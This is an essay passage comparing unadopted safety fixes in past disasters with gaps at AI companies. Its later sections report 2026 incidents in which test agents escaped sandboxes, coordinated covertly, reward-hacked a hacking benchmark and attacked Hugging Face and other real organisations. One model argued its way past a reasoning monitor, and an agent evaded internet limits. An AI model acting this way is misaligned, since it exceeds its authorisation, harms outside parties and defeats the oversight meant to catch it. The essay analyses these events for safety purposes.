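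The American nuclear industry improved after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was partly a case of an unused fix. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. In February 1978, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send plants clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a crew at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the core melted.

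That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It circulates reports of incidents so that plants can learn from each other's near misses. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s, although stricter government rules also contributed to the drop.

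INPO could not always force a company to change. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted its criticism until 1987, when the government regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, which recommends a similar body for AI companies, argues that private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency and public authority. Even together, an industry body and a regulator can miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

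### The cases compared

The table compares the earlier cases with positive train control and fuel-tank inerting. Unless noted otherwise, the delay runs from the first specific proposal to adoption. In most rows a disaster led to adoption, but most of these cases are well known because of a disaster, so the table is not evidence that institutions act only after one. Choosing well-known cases has less effect on how many remedies had been verified, since a disaster can happen whether or not anyone had tested a remedy.

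| Case and remedy | Verified beforehand? | Who knew | What blocked it | Delay | What brought adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle: redesigned booster joint | Partly; fired on a different case | Engineers at Thiokol and NASA | Belief that the risk was acceptable; contract incentives | 11 years | Loss of Challenger |
| Cars: airbags and automatic belts | Yes, though early airbags killed some people | Regulators and carmakers | Industry opposition; public dislike of belt devices; changes of government | 29 years to the airbag deadline | Court ruling, buyers' demand and a 1991 law |
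| General Motors: stronger ignition switch | Yes; later cars had it | Different employees knew different parts | Engineers classed stalling as an inconvenience | 9 years to the recall | A victim's family sued |
| Chernobyl: new control rods | No, but physicists had measured the defect | Designers, scientists and plant directors | Belief that the danger would not arise; secrecy; weak regulator | 9 years from the first proposal to offset the effect | The explosion |
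| Swaps: federal oversight and margin | For standard contracts, not for AIG's | Auditors, regulators and dealers | Legal doubt; trust in large firms; dealers' opposition | 16 years to the law | The 2008 crisis |
| Bank risk: expected shortfall | Better in theory, but would not have prevented the losses | Academics and regulators | Hard to test; banks preferred lower capital | Since 1999; incomplete in December 2026 | The 2008 crisis |
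| Boeing 737 MAX: comparing two sensors | Yes, on the KC-46 tanker | Some Boeing engineers | Wrong assumption about pilots; goal of limiting training | 5 years from the first recorded question | Two crashes and the grounding |
| WannaCry and Equifax: software patches | Yes | NHS trusts; Equifax's security staff | Nobody checked that staff had installed them | 59 and 67 days to the attacks | The attacks |
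| Memory-safe languages | Yes for ordinary programs; more recently for operating systems | Programmers generally | Speed, then retraining and old code | Decades; still partial | Rust, and companies that pay for their own repairs |
| Railways: positive train control | Partly, from the late 1980s | Regulators and railways | High cost; lobbying | 50 years, or a little over 30 from the first working system | Chatsworth and the 2008 law |
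| Airliners: fuel-tank inerting | Yes on military aircraft, not at a cost airlines accepted | The FAA and manufacturers | Cost and weight | 21 years | TWA 800, then a cheaper design |

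## How the disasters entered the argument about AI, 2016 to 2026

Writers on AI have drawn on several of these disasters, some to argue for more technical research and others to argue that the field already does too much of it. One of the earliest contributions to the debate used no historical examples.

### A race that rewards skimping on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford released the paper as a report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

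In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

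Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes care s, the follower can win only by taking care below s − d. Winning that way is worth almost s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore take less care in order to win if s is greater than d/e, so the leader cannot take more care than d/e without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the probability is 80 per cent.

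In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams makes a disaster more likely. Giving the teams more information does too, which the abstract calls surprising. Suppose that there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and that enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take full care, because cutting corners would reduce safety more than it would help them in the race. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader often sees that its lead is small and cuts corners to keep it, and the average probability of disaster is about 42 per cent.

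The teams in this model know exactly what risk they are taking. They are what Vaughan calls amoral calculators, whereas NASA's managers believed that Challenger was safe. The model also assumes that full care always prevents a disaster, which sets p, the probability that a working method exists, to 1. It can therefore explain how competition lowers q, the probability that developers adopt the method, but it provides no evidence about p.

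### The 737 MAX as an argument for research

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a paper on machine learning (training systems on data), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warned that competition might push companies and regulators to take shortcuts. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX disaster.

They wanted a larger community of safety researchers and did not see regulation as the answer. They argued that strong safety rules almost always come after a catastrophe, and that companies can obstruct them by lobbying or by warning that foreign rivals will get ahead. Research would make safe systems cheaper to build, which would reduce the pressure to take shortcuts, and regulators could ask for more if solutions already existed. On this view, technical research raises q as well as p.

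The 737 MAX is an awkward example for this argument, because Boeing already had a solution in the tanker's version of MCAS. The cost of pilot training probably discouraged Boeing from using it on the MAX, and more engineering research would not have reduced that cost.

Hendrycks and colleagues had two better reasons for starting research early. The first was that engineers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a project's development, according to an estimate they cited from a report for the US Department of Defense. The second was that flaws in a solution can take time to find. In the nineteenth century, a proof of the four colour theorem in mathematics passed expert review and stood for years before anyone found the error. They also thought that older engineering methods would not be enough. Safety methods for electromechanical equipment had not carried over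 to software, and they expected the same difficulty in moving from ordinary software to machine learning.

### Organisational failure as its own class of risk

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divided the dangers into four classes: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests. They illustrated organisational risks with Challenger, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. They pointed out that none of these organisations faced strong competition, so ending the AI race would not eliminate accidents.

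This is a fair point about rivals, but an organisation without rivals can still be under pressure. Thiokol's fee depended on cost and delivery, and the Soviet grid needed Chernobyl's electricity. Other writers use the same accidents to show how haste undermines safety.

The authors also thought that AI companies were worse off than the nuclear industry, because reactor designers work from well-established theory, while AI developers cannot explain how their systems work inside. OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model while tidying up code, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

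Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer, have auditors who report to the board, and assign at least 30 per cent of their research scientists to safety. They also recommended that companies be required to present evidence that a system was safe before starting to train it. They described rogue AI as a more technical problem than the other three risks they discussed, so they did not expect better management to solve alignment.

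Also in 2023, some people in the field applied the comparison with dangerous industries to a plan for alignment in which a company makes each AI system a little more capable than the last and uses it to help align the next one. Before each step, somebody has to ask whether the next system will be safe to run, and the company has to be able to stop until the answer is clear.

Stopping is difficult for ordinary reasons. The signs of danger may be subtle, and taking them seriously means giving up a plan. Managers have to find other work for hundreds of people or let them carry on. Researchers who disagree can leave and continue at a competitor. Some organisations, such as nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous systems with very few accidents, but they developed their habits over a long time. One American hospital group that tried to copy them reported a large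 fall in serious accidents after about eight years. Hospitals usually find out about their mistakes much sooner than an AI company might.

The plan also has critics who don't rely on organisational arguments. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies would be counting on AI to solve a problem they doubt they can solve themselves, using a method nobody has used before. Even a perfectly disciplined company that paused before every step might not know how to align the next system.

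### Casper's case for institutions, and the replies

Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) came closest to the strong form of the claim, that existing knowledge is enough and institutions are the obstacle. He reasoned that alignment only makes an AI system do what its operators want. That would be enough for safety if every operator were responsible and well-meaning and the combined effects of many systems caused no harm. But powerful technologies have usually spread, so some operators will eventually be reckless or malicious.

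He compared AI with nuclear technology, where power stations and bombs nearly always do what their users intend and the danger of nuclear war remains because of politics. He also thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with people following the best safety practices of their time. He therefore wanted the field to concentrate on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. He added that leading AI companies benefit from treating the danger as a technical problem, because the solution then requires them to build the technology.

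Nuclear war is a good example of a danger that technical control cannot remove, but it is not an example of a known fix that institutions failed to adopt. The argument about best practices also assumes that those practices are good enough. At Chernobyl they were not, because the reactor could have exploded even when run within the rules.

One of the two main objections in the comments on the essay was that Casper was arguing against a position few people hold, since alignment researchers constantly discuss governance and races between companies. The commenter who raised it guessed that the field's main funders and career advisers already supported governance about as much as technical work.

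The other was that an ignored safety method can still be worth inventing. Laboratories handle dangerous germs at one of four biosafety levels, and level 4 is the strictest. The same commenter complained that a laboratory in Wuhan was studying potential pandemic viruses at level 2. Level 4 was still worth inventing, and some people should make it cheaper and easier to use while others press laboratories to adopt it.

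Casper agreed that it was good to have such protocols. He said he was addressing AI companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He also warned that progress on alignment could speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful. But he also wrote that people were more likely than not "already sufficiently good" at alignment. If he is right about that, p is already high and the strong form follows. As evidence he cited his earlier point about best practices, which concerns how people behave and has little bearing on whether present methods would work on more capable systems. His critics expected future systems to be much harder to align.

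Another commenter doubted that the institutional problem would last. If AI becomes far more competent than people, it should also help solve coordination problems, or at least change them completely. In that case, the institutions that matter are those of the next few decades.

### Four mechanisms mapped onto AI companies

Barkett and colleagues give the most detailed comparison between past disasters and AI companies. They studied Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and identified four mechanisms behind normalisation of deviance.

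| Mechanism | How it works | Main example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who urge caution have to prove the danger | Challenger | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Challenger | Each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard for the next |
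| Structural secrecy | Division of labour keeps information from those who could act on it | Three Mile Island | Safety staff, product teams and leaders work with different information |
| Erosion of independent oversight | The regulator comes to rely on the company | 737 MAX | Companies define, run and enforce their own tests |

They argue that AI companies face all four at once, while each past case mainly illustrated one or two. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but none of the leading AI companies is much more than ten years old. They also cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

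They argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through the procedures. They therefore doubt that extra rules would be enough. They want safety staff who do not report to the managers responsible for release dates, written answers to safety objections, and outside evaluators whom the companies neither fund nor control. Their model for the evaluators is the NTSB, which publishes its findings in full. They also want a company to produce evidence of safety before each stage of a release, so that those who want to stop do not bear the burden of proof.

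Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the analogy. The full evidence of normalisation appears only after a disaster, so they can show at most that conditions at AI companies are consistent with it. Resignations by safety researchers or changes to a company's safety policy could be signs of drift, but they could also mean that the company is learning. Odd behaviour in an AI system is harder to interpret than the measurable erosion of an O-ring, because it is often unclear whether the behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Finally, the analysis treats companies and governments as though they behaved alike.

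They suggest that researchers could distinguish drift from learning by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies and recording what prompted each change. A company that is learning should revise its policy after new safety information, and one that is drifting should revise it after moves by competitors. This is a sensible test, though the two causes will be hard to separate if a competitor's new model also provides new information about what AI can do.

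The analogy has two further weaknesses. First, normalisation of deviance requires a norm to deviate from. NASA's original design allowed no erosion of the O-rings, but AI companies have few standards as definite as that, and the authors themselves observe that industry practice becomes the baseline. Second, oversight cannot erode where it barely existed, and in this respect AI companies look more like carmakers before 1966 than like Boeing after decades of delegated oversight.

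The paper also overstates what people knew at Boeing. It says that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them, but the manager who approved MCAS and some of the engineers had misunderstood how it worked. The FAA managers who overruled their staff did so over the rudder cable, not MCAS. These errors matter little to the paper's main argument, since normalisation of deviance does not require anyone to ignore a danger knowingly, but they matter more when someone cites the paper as proof that people had the fix and refused it.

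One of their recommendations is more funding for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, because evaluators cannot yet confirm that whatever makes a system behave well in tests will also work in ordinary use. So even the most complete organisational argument includes a request for technical knowledge that nobody has yet.

### Institutional lessons without existential risk

Kroll and colleagues come from a different tradition, called systems safety, which treats accidents as a result of how people, machines and rules interact. They list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn:

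- Organisations underestimate risk. Developers of an American healthcare algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent for equivalent conditions.
- Incentives favour growth and speed over safety, as at Boeing.
- Permanent haste uses up safety margins. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion*, which was later lost.
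- People hide bad news. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the model's assumptions. Rising rates helped cause its collapse about two and a half years later.
- Safe components do not guarantee a safe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto operators. After an Uber self-driving car killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver.

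They conclude that an AI model's score on a test of bias or alignment describes only one component, and that whether the model is safe depends on who uses it, for what, and who can stop them. They reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods, which directly contradicts what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021.

Kroll and colleagues take their best evidence from the technology industry. Large internet companies keep their services running through site reliability engineering, which gives each service an error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, it allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Leaders can still overrule the engineers, but company culture discourages this. The method works because managers agreed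 to the limit before they were in a hurry. Kroll and colleagues admit that it also works because failures hurt the company's own business. Where an AI system mainly harms other people, they think regulation has to create the pressure to prevent failures.

An error budget would work poorly for rare catastrophes. A company can count minutes of lost service every month, but the first serious failure of a very powerful system might itself be the catastrophe. Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, which accepts some failure, while safety engineering tries to eliminate defined losses altogether.

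Unlike Barkett and colleagues, Kroll and colleagues refuse to discuss existential risk, meaning catastrophes such as human extinction. They think talk of disasters caused by hypothetical future AI distracts from the harm existing systems do, especially to people who are already disadvantaged. They also think it gives technical experts too much authority over social questions. Anyone who quotes their paper in support of institutional remedies for misaligned AI is therefore using it for a purpose they reject.

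Their position has some merit, because safety engineers need a specific system and specific losses to analyse. But their first lesson covers the failure to imagine what could go wrong, and they recommend exercises in which a team assumes its project has failed and works out why. It is hard to see why such an exercise should exclude the worst outcomes just because they have not happened.

The paper is also inconsistent about what people knew before past disasters. Its abstract blames social and economic forces for inaction on well-known hazards, but a later section says designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen how it could fail. Both kinds of disaster happen, but only those with well-known hazards involve a known fix. The paper also suggests that the Chernobyl operators followed their procedures faithfully, but they let the reactivity margin fall below the permitted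 minimum.

Kroll and colleagues recommend documentation and similar practices, but they point out that researchers have rarely checked whether these make AI systems safer, and they warn that such practices can become empty rituals. Because institutional fixes, like technical ones, can be unverified, much of what they propose is a research programme.

### Whether companies would use a cheap alignment method

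These positions reflect a disagreement about the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. People call it the alignment tax when the method is for alignment.

Optimists expect companies to adopt any alignment method that adds little inconvenience, because customers prefer systems that do what they ask, many employees care about safety, and shareholders gain nothing from a catastrophe. On this view, a company adopts a method when pressure from these groups exceeds the inconvenience, which can include rewriting code, hiring human reviewers or listening to an independent team that keeps objecting. Applied research can remove much of this inconvenience.

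AI companies have already adopted one method of this kind. They routinely adjust their models to suit users' preferences, which makes the models less likely to produce abusive text. But Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2023 that this also makes the models more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous. Because the companies benefit from the method, its adoption is little evidence of what they would do with one that put them at a disadvantage.

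Pessimists reply that competition or haste would prevent the adoption of even a safety method that sacrifices little capability. The race model helps show when they would be right. In the original version, a team that takes full care loses one unit of capability. If it loses k units instead, the leader's level of care is d/(k × e), up to a maximum of 1, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's care from 0.4 to 0.8, and at k = 0.4 the leader takes full care. But if the two teams are exactly level, the winner takes no care, however small k is. Reducing the loss of capability therefore helps most when one team has a clear lead, and may not help in a very close race.

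Haste is a separate problem because it can prevent a fix that costs almost nothing, even when competition is not close. Equifax, General Motors and Boeing all left cheap repairs undone and gained no meaningful advantage.

Other cases support the optimists. Google moved to memory-safe languages once Rust had removed most of their speed disadvantage, and carmakers fitted basic automatic braking to nearly all new cars without a rule requiring it. In both cases the companies had staff whose job was to make the change. Institutions are probably much more likely to adopt a fix that adds little expense or lost performance, but they may still not adopt it.

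### Making a costly fix compulsory

The law can make companies use a safety method they would not choose themselves. A rule that covers every competitor also changes the effect of the tax. In the race model, if a regulator could force both teams to take full care, both scores would fall by the same amount and the leader would keep its lead. This is partly why DuPont could accept limits on CFCs. Congress and the regulators eventually required American airlines to adopt fuel-tank inerting and American railways to adopt positive train control, although the companies had long considered both too expensive.

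Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that regulation does not create technical solutions but gives companies a strong incentive to develop them. This fits the 2021 argument that ready-made solutions allow regulators to ask for more, since research lowers the cost of complying with a rule. Research and regulation also need different people, so funding one need not take skilled staff from the other.

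Mandatory rules also have limits. A regulator must be able to test whether a company has complied, and this was the weak point of the American passive restraint rule in 1972. No such test exists for alignment, which is partly why several of these writers want companies to present their own evidence of safety, although someone independent would still have to judge it. A rule also binds only the countries that adopt it. Banking regulators have spent years waiting for one another to apply an agreed standard, and a government that feared losing an AI race would have a stronger reason to wait.

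## Safeguards missing at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Most of these arguments rest on comparisons with other industries, because until recently AI companies had few serious accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into the computers of outside organisations.

The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. To measure how dangerous a new model could be in a hacker's hands, a company gives it practice targets and counts how many it breaks into. The company turns off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers, because they would hide what the model can do. Safety then depends largely on the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model off the internet. The models work as agents, taking a long series of actions without a person approving each one.

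### The Hugging Face breach

In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI evaluation organisation METR. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

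Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked, so that they could get credit for problems they had not properly solved. The test's makers had unintentionally included some problems that had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198.

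The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own systems, and they found the source the next day.

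There had been earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent posting messages for other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test in which agents were sharing messages, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, staff opened a security incident. They repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages or understand what they meant.

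### A monitor that OpenAI already had

OpenAI already used software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags signs of misconduct. The company ran this monitor on many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. Similarly, Boeing had built a safer version of the 737 MAX's flight-control software for its tanker but did not use it on the MAX.

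The monitor meets the first half of the remedy test because it existed, but the evidence that it would have worked is weaker. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the investigators had improved that monitor using what they learned from the incident, so the version available in early July might have done worse. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, but it measured this after the incident too, with a test it designed for the purpose.

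OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because they would have spoiled the test. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. This looks more like a gap in coverage than a decision to save money.

There is no public evidence that anyone had proposed monitoring these tests, so the monitor may not count as a known fix. Stopping the test more clearly counts as one, because the staff on call considered it on 27 June and decided against it. But stopping that one test might not have been enough. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could already exchange messages, so the model would probably have tried to exchange messages again. Suspending all such tests until someone understood what the agents were doing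 would very probably have prevented the breach.

The knowledge test gives a similar result here to the one for General Motors. One team had seen the agents' messages in May and the staff on call had seen them in June, but the leaders who allowed the tests to resume in July had not heard about them. The obstacle was mostly institutional, although some honest doubt about what the alert meant is understandable, because in June nobody had seen agents cooperate on this scale.

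OpenAI now requires the monitor in all training and testing where its most capable models can use tools. It is also writing down which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch it was on the Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay.

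Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the new controls add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. A company with a fixed amount of computing power could therefore do about a sixth less of that training. This safety tax is a much larger burden than General Motors' 90 cents a car, and a competitor that skipped the controls would gain some advantage.

### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

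Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. In the worst case, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data.

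Nobody had checked before each exercise that the machines were really offline, and nobody was watching the records as the tests ran. Computer security staff routinely do both, and Anthropic agrees that either could have exposed the problem sooner. It later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

Neither company noticed the open connection at the time. In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Before that incident became public, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Anthropic that it had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it of the danger. He added that nothing it had told him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Unless such a warning comes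 to light, this case fails the knowledge test, because Anthropic should have known that the connection was open but there is no sign that it did.

Anthropic had put much effort into other dangers that spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and for roughly a month it froze changes to the tasks it trains its models on. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of those tasks as faulty. Anthropic admits that it overlooked tests in this work, especially those that outside companies ran. Organisations can therefore miss a simple precaution while they work hard on difficult ones.

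Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious record. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the network is closed, check that the problem can be solved, tell the model exactly which targets it may attack, and watch the test as it runs.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's August reforms did not prevent another incident. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

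According to the Press Trust of India, the weak safeguard was again the barrier between the model and the internet. OpenAI had known the remedy for at least a month, having written on 26 August that it was building stronger isolation and that some of its research systems still needed upgrades. The fix was therefore approved and partly adopted, as is common. Airlines were in the same position for years after regulators ordered them to refit their fuel tanks. The difference is that OpenAI had resumed some of the risky work before finishing the upgrades.

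OpenAI responded faster than it had in the summer, when about eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the discovery of the attack. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

### Failures of containment and misbehaviour by the model

In each of these incidents, containment failed to keep agents away from off-limits systems, and the models misbehaved by attacking targets that nobody had authorised them to attack. Companies have long had containment methods, such as closed networks, several independent barriers, live monitoring, and staff with the authority to stop a test. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended.

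These methods are less thoroughly verified than they sound, because engineers developed them for use against human attackers and ordinary software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws its makers did not know about. A closed network is a verified remedy for Anthropic's mistake, but it has not yet been verified against a model that searches for a way out.

No method reliably prevents the misbehaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and did it anyway. Others refused, one because it considered the intrusion "clearly unethical". OpenAI traced part of the problem to reward hacking. Some training had rewarded the model when it cheated by taking shortcuts that its developers did not intend.

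Anthropic first judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the incidents where they had added stronger signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish its task. In a simulation of such an exercise, it did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic could not find a single cause, and its checks before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

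In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for an exercise. The model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

Removing training tasks that are open to cheating probably reduces misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. But Anthropic had been removing such tasks for months before it discovered the July incidents. Some stayed in because human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms.

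Misbehaviour can also defeat containment. Anthropic tried out several safeguards on the records of its first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity filters from a public model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters from Anthropic's programming tool, which block dangerous actions | Would have blocked two |
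| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

The last type of monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A safeguard that relies on a model's account of itself can fail for the same reason the model misbehaves.

### Training pauses and a withdrawn pledge

The companies also showed some caution. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally dangerous as a hacking tool. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, according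 to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks after its own incidents, according to Nolan (2026).

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is probably the strongest evidence against the view that AI companies ignore warnings. By contrast, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after a crash that killed 189 people.

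More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have called for slower AI development. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff signed a letter asking for coordination, and that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to slow the whole industry. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He argued that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do, and that a laboratory running unsafe experiments should be shut down, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports.

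But these pauses were voluntary, and companies can withdraw commitments to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

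This closely matches the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. The reason may be sound, since a pause by one company might do little except change who comes first. But under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, a policy change that a company justifies by its competitors' behaviour counts as drift, not learning. Anthropic still paused some training five months later without the pledge, although pausing some tasks for several weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a whole model would have been.

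### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, criticised the company in *The Atlantic* after resigning. He wrote that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He argued that failures are certain because the company fixes safety problems only once they appear. According to Tom's Hardware, his examples were the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

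The warnings that OpenAI passed over in May and June support Robinson's view. OpenAI had already conceded part of that view in August, when it said that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings had contributed to the breach. The shelved release is evidence against the view, because OpenAI acted before the public had used the model. Robinson also objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. A reasonable defence of the practice is that small failures now can teach a company to avoid large ones later. That defence is weakest for irreversible failures, which worry Robinson most.

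Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the layers of protection found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. Layers help most when they fail independently. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the model's own reasoning and the same false reasoning misleads both, they may still miss nearly one in ten. AI developers also lack the kind of theory that reactor designers rely on, and Robinson points out that a model may recognise an alignment test and behave differently elsewhere. His advice would therefore help more with containing models than with preventing misbehaviour.

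### Proposals for independent audits

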